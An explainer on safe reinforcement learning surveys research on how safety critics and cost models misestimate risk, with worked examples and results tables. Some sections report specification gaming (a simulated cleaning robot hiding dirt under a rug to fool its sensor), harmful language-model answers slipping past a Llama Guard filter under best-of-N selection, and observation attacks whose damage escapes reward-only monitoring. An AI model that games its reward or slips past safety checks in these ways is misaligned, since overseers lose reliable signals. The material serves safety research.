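In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured the bias in CPO and the PID Lagrangian method. At several points in training, they compared the critic's estimates for various states with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes run under the current policy. Both algorithms consistently and significantly underestimated cost in all the environments shown.

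This comparison shows that the bias exists, but not what causes it. Both algorithms collect new data after each policy update, so the critic is soon trained on the real cost of the actions it underestimated. A network whose predictions start near zero would also underestimate cost until training corrected it, and having few violations in the data could add to the error.

Selection is more likely to be the cause in algorithms that reuse old data, because the critic's targets depend more on its own estimates. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm of this kind. They compared its cost estimates with averages over 100 episodes and found that it severely underestimated costs and complied poorly with the budget.

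### Using several critics

Fujimoto and colleagues reduce the bias in reward by training two critics and using the lower estimate. For cost, the equivalent correction uses the higher estimate. In the ten-action example, suppose the agent chooses with the first critic, and a second critic has independent errors of the same size. The higher of their two estimates for the chosen action averages about 1.02, which is almost exactly right. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is only about 0.67, and if their errors are identical, it remains 0.23.

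Two critics trained on the same data are likely to share errors. When Gao and colleagues added this correction to the PID Lagrangian method, it reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it.

Wu and colleagues train several critics and estimate cost as the mean of their predictions plus k standard deviations. If the critics predict an average cost of 20 with a standard deviation of 4, then k = 2 gives an estimate of 28. With a budget of 25, the agent treats this policy as unsafe even though the average prediction is within the budget. The correction grows with the critics' disagreement, which serves as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

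A higher k improves compliance but excludes some safe policies. Wu and colleagues therefore add a squared penalty to the Lagrangian objective, which makes the policy fluctuate less near a good solution. The agent then collects more data around that solution, the critics' estimates differ less, and the safety margin shrinks. Their full method, CAL, used k = 0.5 on the two tasks in this test, and its cost fluctuated less than that of the version with only the raised estimate.

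### A memory of unsafe states

The method that Gao and colleagues propose, memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation (MICE), adds cost near places where the agent has already been unsafe. It has three parts:

1. A memory stores unsafe states visited by the previous policy. A random projection compresses each state to fewer numbers, which makes comparisons faster while roughly preserving distances.
2. For each new state, the algorithm finds the ten most similar states in memory. A neighbour at distance l has a similarity of 0.001/(l² + 0.001), and the extra cost, c_I, is the square root of the summed similarities. Ten exact matches give 3.16, while ten neighbours at a distance of 0.1 give 0.95. The algorithm then normalises these values.
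3. The critic learns from c + βc_I plus its discounted prediction for the next state, where c is the ordinary cost. The factor β controls how much the extra cost counts.

After each update, β changes according to

β ← max{ 0, γⁿ( β − αε/c_I ) },

where n is the number of updates, α is the step size and ε is the critic's estimate minus the true value. The algorithm approximates the true value with costs from recorded trajectories. If the critic underestimates cost, ε is negative, which pushes β up. As the bias disappears, so does that push.

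The factor γⁿ also shrinks β on a fixed schedule. With γ = 0.99, it falls to 0.37 after 100 updates and below 0.01 after 500, so the extra cost fades even if the bias persists. Gao and colleagues need this decay for their proof that the critic converges to the correct values. The proof also assumes a finite environment in which the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous actions that safe exploration is meant to avoid.

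In tests on four navigation tasks and four tasks with speed limits, with six training runs per method, MICE exceeded the budget less than the algorithms it builds on. It earned similar or better reward in most cases. The critic's measured bias also approached zero, which suggests that MICE does more than make the agent cautious.

An ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method, supports this reading. Gao and colleagues replaced the memory-based cost with a fixed extra cost of 3, 5 or 15. All three reduced performance, and a cost of 5 led to more violations than a cost of 3. Extra cost has to be added in the right places to help, because a fixed amount, like any constant error, doesn't change which actions look safer.

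MICE can add that cost only near hazards the agent has encountered. Gao and colleagues suggest that the memory also prevents forgetting, but it holds samples from the previous policy, so it can lose a hazard that the policy avoided.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, build overestimation into the critic's training. They adapt conservative Q-learning, a method that keeps agents trained on fixed datasets from overestimating reward, and reverse its sign. Their safety critic minimises

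α( E_data[ Q(s, a) ] − E_π[ Q(s, a) ] ) + ½ E_data[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ],

where α is a fixed weight. The last term is the usual error relative to the Bellman target. The first part lowers the predicted risk of actions in the data and raises it for actions that the current policy would take. When the two sets of actions match, the effects cancel. When the policy moves towards actions that are rare in the data, their predicted risk rises.

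If a critic could fit each action separately, an action's predicted risk would equal its target plus α(p/q − 1), where p is how often the policy takes the action and q is how often the action appears in the data. With two actions, if the first has p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, its predicted risk is 2α too high. The second then has p = 0.7 and q = 0.9, and its predicted risk is 0.22α too low. The critic overestimates the policy's average risk by 0.44α, so it is conservative overall even though it underestimates the risk of the second action.

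The deliberate overestimate matters because the agent also filters its actions, much as SQRL does. It takes the action with the lowest predicted risk from up to 100 candidates. Choosing the lowest of many estimates also creates the bias toward underestimating risk, so the overestimate has to be large enough to outweigh it.

A candidate's estimated probability of failure should also fall below (1 − γ)(χ − V), where χ is the allowed probability of failure per episode and V is the failure rate in the last round. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and V = 0.01, this threshold is 0.0002. If V exceeds χ, the threshold is negative, so no candidate can pass and the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate.

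Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks that included avoiding traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. The method cut failure rates by up to 50 percent compared with earlier methods, while earning similar or higher reward. Stricter limits led to fewer failures but slower learning. Even with a limit of 0, the agent failed quite often at first, because a new critic is inaccurate and needs examples of failures to learn to recognize them. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

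### Searching for a better cost function

He, Zhao and Liu (2023) observe in *AutoCost* that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian keep committing violations even with a budget of 0. They blame the cost function rather than the critic, because a cost that appears only after contact with a hazard gives the agent too little information about the approach.

Simple changes had mixed effects. Setting the cost budget to −1 stopped CPO's violations but greatly reduced its reward, and negative budgets made no real difference to PPO-Lagrangian. He et al. also tried adding a cost for every movement towards the nearest hazard. With this cost, PPO-Lagrangian had almost zero violations and a satisfactory reward, while CPO had zero violations but performed the task badly.

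AutoCost therefore searches for an extra cost function. Each candidate is a neural network with 41 parameters that takes the hazard sensor readings as input. In each round, the method trains both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with each of 50 candidates, keeps the 10 percent with the fewest violations, and randomly changes them to create the next 50. If more than 10 percent reach zero violations, it keeps the ones with the highest reward among them.

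He and colleagues ran the search on a Goal task with the Point robot and circular hazards, then tested the best function it found on other tasks, obstacles and robots. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both reached zero violations after training in most tests, though with less reward. With the Doggo robot, only PPO-Lagrangian succeeded, because CPO failed to learn the task with or without the extra cost.

AutoCost's winning function adds cost in a band around each hazard. This resembles MICE, except that AutoCost's extra cost is permanent and MICE's fades. A hand-made margin three times the original size also eliminated violations, but the agent earned much less reward. The results don't settle which diagnosis is right, because extra cost near a hazard would help whether the original signal was too sparse or the critic underestimated the danger.

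The search also takes a lot of compute, with 100 training runs per round. The zero-violation results apply only to finished policies and exclude violations committed during the search.

### Limiting exploration as well as bias

Accurate cost predictions don't control cost during training unless the agent uses them when it explores. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (March 2026) presents COX-Q, a method that combines cost-limited exploration with critics designed to resist underestimation.

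To explore, COX-Q shifts the policy's proposed action before the agent takes it. If the predicted cost is within the budget, COX-Q shifts the action toward higher predicted reward. If the predicted cost is over the budget, it looks for a direction that doesn't reduce predicted reward or increase predicted cost. It also limits the size of the shift; with a budget of 10, a predicted cost of 8 and a slope of 4, the largest allowed shift is (10 − 8)/4 = 0.5.

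This limit depends on the critic's cost predictions, so it can be too loose when the critic underestimates cost. If the true cost in the example is 9.5, the largest safe shift is 0.125, and the critic's error lets the agent move four times as far as is safe. COX-Q also reduces the maximum shift when recently measured costs exceed the budget, a check that does not depend on the critic.

COX-Q uses several critics that each estimate a range of possible total costs instead of one average. It pools their estimates and can discard the lowest before calculating a training target. If the pooled values are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9, discarding the lowest raises the average from 3 to 3.75.

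In tasks with speed limits, COX-Q kept training costs near or below the budget. In navigation tasks, where costs are rarer, discarding low values could suppress learning, so the researchers kept them all. They instead trained the policy on a cautious estimate of conditional value at risk, the average cost in the worst outcomes.

After the early underestimation in navigation tasks described earlier, the critic's bias approached zero, while the critics of competing methods stayed too pessimistic or unstable. Removing the cost limit on exploration made little difference because reward and cost conflicted in less than 10 percent of early steps. The paper concludes that underestimation, rather than exploration, is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse.

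### When pessimism stops learning

A pessimistic agent can fail to do anything useful. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu et al., 2025) shows this in a small maze with two routes to a goal. The short route usually has a low cost, but a guard occasionally appears and makes the cost very high. The long route has a fixed cost within the budget. An agent trained to limit its worst-case cost should take the long route, but when the guard was rare enough, the agent took neither route.

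McCarthy and colleagues attribute the agent's failure to find the long route to cautious exploration: the agent overestimated the route's cost and didn't explore enough to correct the estimate. Their method, ORAC, uses a separate exploration policy that favours actions with optimistic estimates of reward and cost, while the main policy remains cautious. With ORAC, the agent found the long route.

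The driving tests in the COX-Q paper show that optimistic exploration has its own drawback. Each collision carried a cost of 10 against a budget of 0.01, so the agents had almost no room for error. The table gives results from 2,000 test drives per scenario, and its last column lists the number of collisions and road departures during training. A timeout means the car failed to reach its destination within 60 seconds.

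| Scenario | Method | Test collisions | Test timeouts | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | CAL | 186 | 1 | 1,544 |
| | ORAC | 97 | 887 | 3,215 |
| | COX-Q | 99 | 0 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | CAL | 23 | 1 | 739 |
| | ORAC | 18 | 12 | 3,589 |
| | COX-Q | 12 | 0 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | CAL | 36 | 17 | 1,675 |
| | ORAC | 28 | 86 | 3,837 |
| | COX-Q | 21 | 5 | 1,794 |

When overtaking, ORAC had about as few collisions as COX-Q but failed to finish 44 percent of its drives, so exploring optimistically did not prevent an overcautious final policy. ORAC also had about two to three times as many unsafe events in training as COX-Q, which finished more of its drives. CAL had fewer unsafe events in training than COX-Q in every scenario. Each method had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

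Other researchers treat overestimation as the error to prevent. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, multiply each reward by a weight that depends on the episode's estimated total cost, which is the cost so far plus the critic's prediction. With a budget of 25, the weight is almost 1 for an estimated total of 20, but falls to 0.67 at 24, 0 at 25 and −2 at 26. An overestimate of 2 can therefore turn a reward for acceptable behaviour into a penalty.

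Zhang and Guo add 0.1 times the squared prediction to the critic's training loss, which pulls its estimates towards zero. They also cap each prediction at the budget, and they double the budget at the start of training, then gradually return it to normal over 50 rounds.

The penalty can make the critic's predictions far too low. A critic that minimised this loss exactly would predict (c + γQ′)/1.1, where Q′ is its prediction for the next state. With γ = 0.99, this has the same effect as dividing the immediate cost by 1.1 and lowering the discount factor to 0.9. For the agent that is unsafe on 2.5 percent of its steps, the prediction would fall from 2.5 to about 0.23. The measured cost so far still provides a safeguard, but a late one, because the weight turns negative only once the agent has used up its budget.

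Zhang and Guo found that removing the penalty lowered reward for much of training, although the final reward was similar. They did not measure the critic's bias, so the penalty's benefit could come from more stable training rather than less overestimation. Using the normal budget from the start hurt more on the harder of two navigation tasks, where reward was much lower and varied more between runs. These results, from three runs per version, suggest that pessimism is most harmful early in training, when the critic is least accurate.

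A known safe policy reduces the danger of early mistakes but does not remove the trade-off between pessimism and exploration. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, the agent switches to such a policy when a pessimistic critic predicts too much cost. The paper varied the degree of pessimism and found the trade-off to be inherent. A more pessimistic critic makes the agent switch sooner, so the agent learns less about what its own policy could do safely.

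## What happens when the critic misses a hazard

The corrections in the previous section help when a critic predicts too little cost near hazards the agent has already encountered. A critic can also predict no cost for a dangerous action, usually because its training data contain no example of the harm. Whether the agent recovers from this error depends on where the cost signal comes from and whether the critic keeps learning.

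### A choice between two actions

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) describes the simplest case. An agent with a cost budget of 0 chooses once between two actions, and the cost predictor's training data does not include the unsafe event.

| Action | Reward | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 |

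Suppose the policy takes the unsafe action with probability p. With the true costs, the Lagrangian objective would be p − λp, so any multiplier λ above 1 would make the agent choose the safe action. With the learned costs, the objective is p − λ · 0 = p, which is highest at p = 1 for every λ.

The multiplier in this example is updated from the measured cost, which is 1 every time, so it keeps rising by its step size α at each update. With α = 0.01, it reaches 10 after 1,000 updates, but it multiplies a predicted cost difference of zero, so the policy stays unsafe. The other methods fail too. A filter that rejects actions above a risk threshold accepts both actions, a recovery policy never takes over, and CPO finds no policy change that would lower the predicted cost.

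A multiplier updated from the predicted cost would stay the same, so engineers would see no sign of trouble. If it is updated from the measured cost, they can at least see that it keeps rising while the cost doesn't fall.

If the critic learns a very small cost for the hazard instead of zero, the agent's switch to the safe action is long delayed but not prevented. With a learned cost of 0.01 for the unsafe action, the agent would switch once λ passed 100, which takes 10,000 updates at the same step size. Shmueli and Shperberg's own algorithm would switch much sooner, because it rescales the cost advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. The cost difference between the two actions would then be as large as the reward difference, so a λ just above 1 would be enough. But rescaling can't enlarge a difference of exactly zero, and it enlarges noise as well as real differences.

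### When new violations repair the critic

In the counterexample, the unsafe event never enters the training data. That doesn't stay true for long in CA-MAMBA, the paper's proposed algorithm for training teams of agents. CA-MAMBA trains its policies on episodes from a learned simulator of the environment, but it also keeps collecting real episodes. Before each round of policy updates, it retrains its cost predictors on the recorded costs. Each time an agent chooses the unsafe action, it adds an example with a cost of 1, so the predicted cost rises until the agent switches to another action.

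As with RLSF, the repair requires further violations, so it's acceptable only where they are survivable. The environment also has to return a cost for the hazard, and the hazard has to be detectable from the critic's input. If 5 percent of otherwise identical states in Safety Gym contained an object that the lidars can't detect, retraining would raise the predicted cost to 0.05 in all of them, and the agent still couldn't distinguish the states it should avoid.

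If the critic learns a hazard late, the agent can be left with too large a penalty. When the budget is 0, measured cost can never fall below it, so the multiplier λ never decreases. If the critic took 500 updates to learn the hazard in the example above, λ would stay at 5 or higher afterward.

Shmueli and Shperberg tested how different multipliers affect behaviour in a simulated StarCraft battle between two teams of eight soldiers. The cost was the number of soldiers the team lost. If any enemies remained at the end, the team's survivors generally counted too. The cost limit was 0, and each row averages three runs.

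| How the multiplier was set | Multiplier after 100,000 steps | Cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| From simulated cost | 0.22 | 2.49 | 95% |
| From measured cost | 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

Giving weight to the learned costs cut losses by more than half. But with a multiplier of 5, the agents avoided combat and nearly every battle timed out at full cost. These agents had the penalty from the start, so an agent that already knew its task might cope better with a sudden increase.

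Retraining didn't make the predictions accurate, either. In 17 of 18 runs, the simulated cost over 14 steps was lower than the real cost, by about a third in the two main settings. In the StarCraft battle, the cost predictors' average error was less than 1 percent of the real cost, so it explains little of this gap. The simulator's error in predicting the team's next states could explain more, because it tended to lower the simulated cost. This suggests that the simulated team got into danger too rarely, which better cost labels would not correct. Shmueli and Shperberg did not measure how often the predictors recognised the exact steps on which a soldier died, so the predictors could have missed deaths despite their low average error.

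### How Safe RLHF learns what is harmful

In language-model training, no environment supplies a cost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to the same prompt. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a cost model for harm in *Safe RLHF*. The language model is the policy, and each complete answer counts as one action with one reward and one cost.

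Paid annotators first marked each answer as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers by helpfulness and, separately, by harmlessness. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful answer, the cost model C minimises

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

where s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one, and σ converts a score into a probability. The first term teaches the ranking. The other two push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it. If a harmful answer scores 1.5 and a safe one −0.5, the model gives an 88 percent probability that the first is the more harmful, 82 percent that it is harmful, and 62 percent that the second is safe.

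Training then maximises the language model's average reward, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost score below a limit. Dai and colleagues wanted to keep every answer's score at or below zero, but they constrained the average instead because the stricter limit is hard to enforce. Scores can be negative, so safe answers can offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers that score −1 balance one that scores 9.

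The multiplier also depends on the cost model's scores, not on human judgements of the new answers. A harm that the cost model misses therefore changes neither the policy's preferences nor the multiplier. In the two-action example, λ would never rise.

Dai and colleagues kept the cost model fixed while the language model trained, but they ran three rounds of training. In each round, people labelled answers from the latest language model, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models on those labels. From the second round, they also searched for prompts that got around the model's safety training. Human labellers judged 53.08 percent of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 percent after the third round.

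The experiments did not include a cost model kept fixed for all three rounds, so we can't tell how much the retraining contributed. The cost models' accuracy at separating safe from harmful answers fell from 95.6 percent in the first round to about 85 percent in the next two, perhaps because the added prompts were harder to judge.

### Optimising hard against a fixed model

A model can be accurate on average and still be a poor target for training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimisation can concentrate on answers whose reward the model greatly overestimates. An agent trained against a cost critic is biased in the same way toward actions whose costs the critic underestimates.

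The most direct comparison between fixed and retrained models concerns reward rather than cost. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model against even smaller reward models. A much larger reward model, standing in for human judges, supplied the "true" score. In the first round, the true score turned negative once the policy had moved far from its starting point, at a KL divergence of about 200.

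After four rounds of retraining, the true score stayed positive even at that distance, as long as the policy restarted from its original version each time. Combining the labels from all rounds worked best. The collapse also disappeared when each reward model used only the latest labels, so fresh answers from a recent policy must have helped, in addition to any benefit from extra data.

Policies that continued training from their previous version were much harder to correct. In one such setup, the average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the reward model had new data. If cost models behave similarly, correcting the cost model may not fix a policy that has already learned to exploit it.

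In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) tested a fixed safety filter without any further training. For each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, they sampled up to 256 answers from a language model. The filter, Llama Guard 3, removed answers it classified as unsafe, and the researchers selected the remaining answer that a reward model scored highest. They then used a separate classifier to check whether the selected answer was harmful.

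With a reward model from the Safe RLHF project, the share of harmful answers rose from 9.1 percent with one sample to 13.4 percent with 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8 percent. The sampled answers and the filter's decisions were the same in both cases, so only the ranking could explain the difference. At 256 samples, a harmful answer outscored every accepted safe one in 11.7 percent of cases with the first reward model and 5.3 percent with Skywork.

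A missed hazard therefore matters most when the unsafe action earns more reward than the safe one. In the two-action example, a critic that missed the hazard would do no damage if the unsafe action earned less. If it earns more, enough search is likely to find even a rare miss. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, passes the filter and has a higher reward score than any safe answer. Choosing the best of 3,000 answers would then return a harmful one 95 percent of the time. Wachi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that methods that repeatedly steer toward high scores could make the problem worse.

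Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, examined the cost model from Safe RLHF and found that it mostly erred by rejecting safe answers. Of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF language model, it accepted 94, and human experts judged 8 of those unsafe. It rejected at least 628 answers that the experts considered safe. One was advice to call a locksmith, given to a novelist who had asked how a character could pick a lock. Pandit and colleagues conclude that the cost model reacts to alarming words instead of meaning, and that it can accept harmful answers that lack such words.

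They also argue that the training method is flawed, because the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of safety labels and can push a safe answer's score above zero. This explanation of the keyword problem is weaker than the evidence for the problem, because it doesn't follow from the formula Dai and colleagues give, which includes both answers' safety labels in every comparison. At a score of zero, each label pushes a safe answer's score down with a gradient of 0.5, and a comparison with a lower-scoring answer pushes it up with a smaller gradient.

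Pandit and colleagues' rival system gave 14 unsafe answers to 120 prompts designed to defeat safety training, compared with 98 for Safe RLHF. However, they scored the answers with their own cost model, which they had also used to train their language model. In human comparisons over a larger set of prompts, their system had a smaller advantage, with a 59 percent win rate for harmlessness.

Other successors strengthen the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) presents a method designed to guarantee, with high probability, that the trained model stays within the cost limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. These stricter limits apply to learned scores, so they can't exclude a harm that the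 cost model scores as safe.

### When the observation is wrong

An agent can also miss a hazard because its sensors are inaccurate. The car in the earlier braking example travels at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop. If its sensor adds 2 metres to every distance, a policy that brakes at the last safe moment starts braking 8 metres from the wall and hits it at about 4.5 metres per second. A critic that receives the same reading rates the car as safe until it can no longer stop in time, even if the critic's predictions are perfect for correct readings.

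Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied deliberately induced errors of this kind in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. An attacker changes a trained agent's observations, within a small bound, but not the real state. One attacker uses the agent's cost critic to find the change that leads to the action with the highest estimated cost, and another uses the reward critic to do the same for estimated reward.

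The second attack, which pushes the agent toward higher reward, was both strong and hard to notice. In many constrained tasks, the agent could earn more by breaking the cost limit, so the attack also led it into danger. Its reward stayed high, so someone who monitored only task performance would see nothing wrong. As a defence, Liu and colleagues trained agents on episodes in which an attacker altered the observations, so that the policy learned to meet the cost limit under attack.

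### When the cost definition is wrong

In all these cases, the harm would count as a cost if the agent or its cost model recognised it. A written cost function can also leave out a harm altogether, in which case a critic can miss the harm even if it predicts the cost perfectly.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a robot that moves around a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot should carry the dirt to the bin, but its reward comes from a sensor that counts cells without visible dirt. Covering dirt with a rug raises that count as much as removing it. An agent trained on this reward covered two patches and delivered none to the bin.

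Osei then added a cost of 1 each time the robot covers dirt, and a cost of 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. In this grid, these two rules account for every way to satisfy the sensor without delivering dirt:

sensor gain = deliveries + cost.

A delivered patch adds 1 to the sensor gain and 1 to deliveries. A covered patch, or one the robot is still carrying at the end, adds 1 to the sensor gain and 1 to the cost. An untouched patch adds nothing. If a designer capped the cost at K, deliveries would be at least the sensor gain minus K in every episode. A robot that does nothing also satisfies this bound, so the bound doesn't guarantee any deliveries.

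The experiment used a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost instead of a cap. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. Osei reports that it also held no undelivered dirt, but this is inconsistent with the figures. The sensor gain was 3 and the cost was 1. Since the agent covered nothing, that cost can only have come from dirt it was still carrying.

Besides having the penalty, the new agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations in the replay buffer, and the agent's deliveries fell back toward those of the original agent. The penalty alone was evidently not enough to sustain honest cleaning.

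The equation holds only because the grid gives the robot no other way to inflate the sensor gain. Suppose the robot could also push dirt behind a cupboard, where the sensor can't see it. Each patch it hid would add 1 to the sensor gain and nothing to deliveries or cost. A critic trained on this cost would correctly predict 0, and more experience wouldn't change that prediction. The multiplier wouldn't rise, because the measured cost would be 0.

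Comparing predicted with measured cost can therefore reveal a faulty critic but not a faulty definition of cost. To find a faulty definition, someone has to check the result that the cost was meant to protect. This is easy in Osei's simulator, which counts deliveries, but with a real robot a person would have to look behind the cupboard.

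## Reading the critic's output as a probability

Discounting makes a safety critic's output lower than the actual chance of a violation, and training errors distort it further. Engineers can correct some of these errors with recorded data, as long as the agent continues to encounter similar situations.

### How discounting hides a certain failure

With γ = 0.95, an accurate critic assigns a value of 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.077 to a violation that is certain to happen in 50 steps, and 0.08 to an 8 percent chance of an immediate violation. It therefore scores the certain violation as slightly safer.

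A filter that rejects values of 0.078 or more would stop the smaller risk and accept the certain failure. In general, a filter with threshold ε accepts a violation k steps ahead whenever its probability p is below ε/γ^k. The table shows how this limit changes with distance for ε = 0.1.

| Steps until the violation | Accepted if the probability is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 30 | 47% |
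| 45 or more | No limit |

A late warning does no harm if the agent can still escape. Here the filter first rejects a guaranteed violation when it is 44 steps away, so a ship that needs 60 steps to turn away would get its warning 16 steps too late. Lowering the threshold to 0.046 would give the warning in time, but the filter would then also reject a 5 percent chance of an immediate violation.

A critic can avoid the problem by predicting, without a discount, whether a violation will occur within a fixed number of steps. Its output is then meant as an ordinary probability, which engineers can check against how often violations occur.

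### Measuring calibration

A critic is calibrated if violations follow 10 percent of the states it rates 0.1, 70 percent of the states it rates 0.7, and so on. To measure this, researchers sort n predictions into bins and compare each bin's average prediction with the share of its states that led to a violation. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions n_k in each bin:

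ECE = Σ (n_k / n) · | average prediction − observed frequency |.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each prediction p and the outcome y, which is 1 if a violation followed and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)².

Lower is better for both. Suppose a critic rates 80 states 0.1 and 20 states 0.7. Violations follow 16 states in the first group (20 percent) and 14 in the second (70 percent). The table compares this critic with a corrected version and with one that gives every state the overall violation rate.

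| Predictions for the two groups | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.178 |
| 0.2 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.170 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.210 |

The last critic is perfectly calibrated but useless as a filter, because it can't distinguish one state from another. The Brier score penalizes this because it is the sum of a calibration error and a term for how well the predictions separate the outcomes (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, 2026). For the first critic, these are 0.008 and 0.170, and recalibrating the predictions removes only the 0.008.

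Both measures can make a poor critic look accurate when violations are rare. If one state in 1,000 leads to a violation, a critic that always outputs 0 has an ECE and a Brier score of 0.001. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that a critic is accurate near hazards.

### Recalibrating with held-out data

Recalibration leaves the trained network unchanged and learns a function that converts its raw scores into better probabilities. The function is fitted to examples the network did not train on. Temperature scaling stretches and shifts the raw scores, while isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls, so higher scores never become lower probabilities.

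In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predicted from recent camera images whether a system would be safe a set number of frames later. They tested this on a simulated racing car, a simulated pole on a cart, and a small physical car. For each predictor, they tried several recalibration methods and kept the one with the lowest ECE. The table gives the results for a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, at the longest horizons.

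| System | Frames ahead | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 180 | 0.139 | 0.009 |
| Pole on a cart | 30 | 0.739 | 0.006 |
| Physical car | 90 | 0.280 | 0.075 |

The Brier scores are less convincing. Recalibration reportedly lowered the score of a recurrent network on the racing car from 0.197 to 0.002. A score that low would require the network to classify more than 99 percent of cases correctly, but before recalibration it rated 27 percent of unsafe cases as safe.

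Mao and colleagues also calculated a margin for each bin that should contain its calibration error at least 95 percent of the time. In tests, the margins held in 96 to 98.5 percent of cases and averaged between 0.04 and 0.09. The guarantee covers a bin's average, which can hide large differences between situations. For example, if 90 percent of the cars in a bin stay safe, four-fifths of them may have been certain to stay safe while the rest had only a 50 percent chance.

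### Calibrating predictions throughout an episode

A robot's chance of success changes during a task, but the outcome is known only at the end. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues extend the Brier score to this setting by comparing the prediction at each step with the final outcome. They prove that the best predictor under this score is the policy's value function, with a reward of 1 for success and no discount. The Bellman update used to train critics can therefore also calibrate predictions, with the actual outcome as the target at the last step.

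One study used Bellman updates to train a small recurrent network to predict whether a robot would succeed at its task. The network's input was the internal signals of a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. In five of six comparisons on tasks absent from the training data, the network had a lower (better) Brier score than one trained conventionally, with the final outcome as the target at every step. On one physical robot arm, for example, the score fell from 0.288 to 0.215.

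Better-calibrated predictions were sometimes worse at ranking failures. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues used a simpler network, the Bellman updates also improved the Brier score in five of six comparisons, but by their measure the predictions separated failures from successes less well in all six. A filter that only needs to pick out the riskiest actions could therefore do worse with the better-calibrated predictor.

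### What disagreement between critics measures

A prediction of 0.5 can mean that both outcomes are equally likely or that the critic has too little data to predict the outcome. An ensemble, a group of critics trained separately from different random starting weights, helps distinguish these cases. The critics' predictions tend to differ more where they have less data, so their disagreement gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

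Suppose half the critics predict a 0.1 chance of a violation and half predict 0.9. The average prediction is 0.5, and an event with that probability has a variance of 0.25. Disagreement between the critics accounts for 0.16 of this. The other 0.09 is the average of p(1 − p) across the critics, which is the variance they attribute to chance. If every critic predicted 0.5, the whole 0.25 would be chance, and more data would not reduce it.

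An algorithm can add a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement to the predicted cost, as Wu and colleagues do, or hand over control when the disagreement is high. Evidential critics estimate the same uncertainty with a single network. But critics trained on data without violations may all predict a risk near zero, making the ensemble appear certain.

### Setting a threshold from recorded failures

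Conformal prediction sets a threshold that limits how often a filter misses a failure, even if the critic's scores are poor estimates of probability. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used it in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* to stop a robot arm from spilling rice as it tilted an opaque bottle that was either full or empty. A world model, a learned simulator of what the robot would observe next, predicted the chance of a spill for each planned sequence of movements.

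One version of the world model used only a camera, which could not show whether the bottle was full. It gave more than half of the movement sequences that caused spills a predicted chance below 0.2. A second version also used a touch sensor on the gripper. The researchers set a threshold for each version as follows:

1. They recorded 50 trajectories that ended in a spill and kept them out of training.
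2. For each trajectory, they took the movement sequence that caused the spill and noted the highest chance of a spill that the model had predicted during it.
3. They chose a target miss rate of 12 percent, then put the 50 predictions in order and used the sixth lowest as the threshold. The filter blocks any sequence whose predicted chance reaches this value.

The guarantee assumes that a new spill resembles the recorded ones, so its prediction is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions among theirs. The filter misses the spill only if the prediction falls in one of the six lowest positions, which has a probability of 6/51, or 11.8 percent. Each trajectory counts once because successive steps of the same trajectory are not independent.

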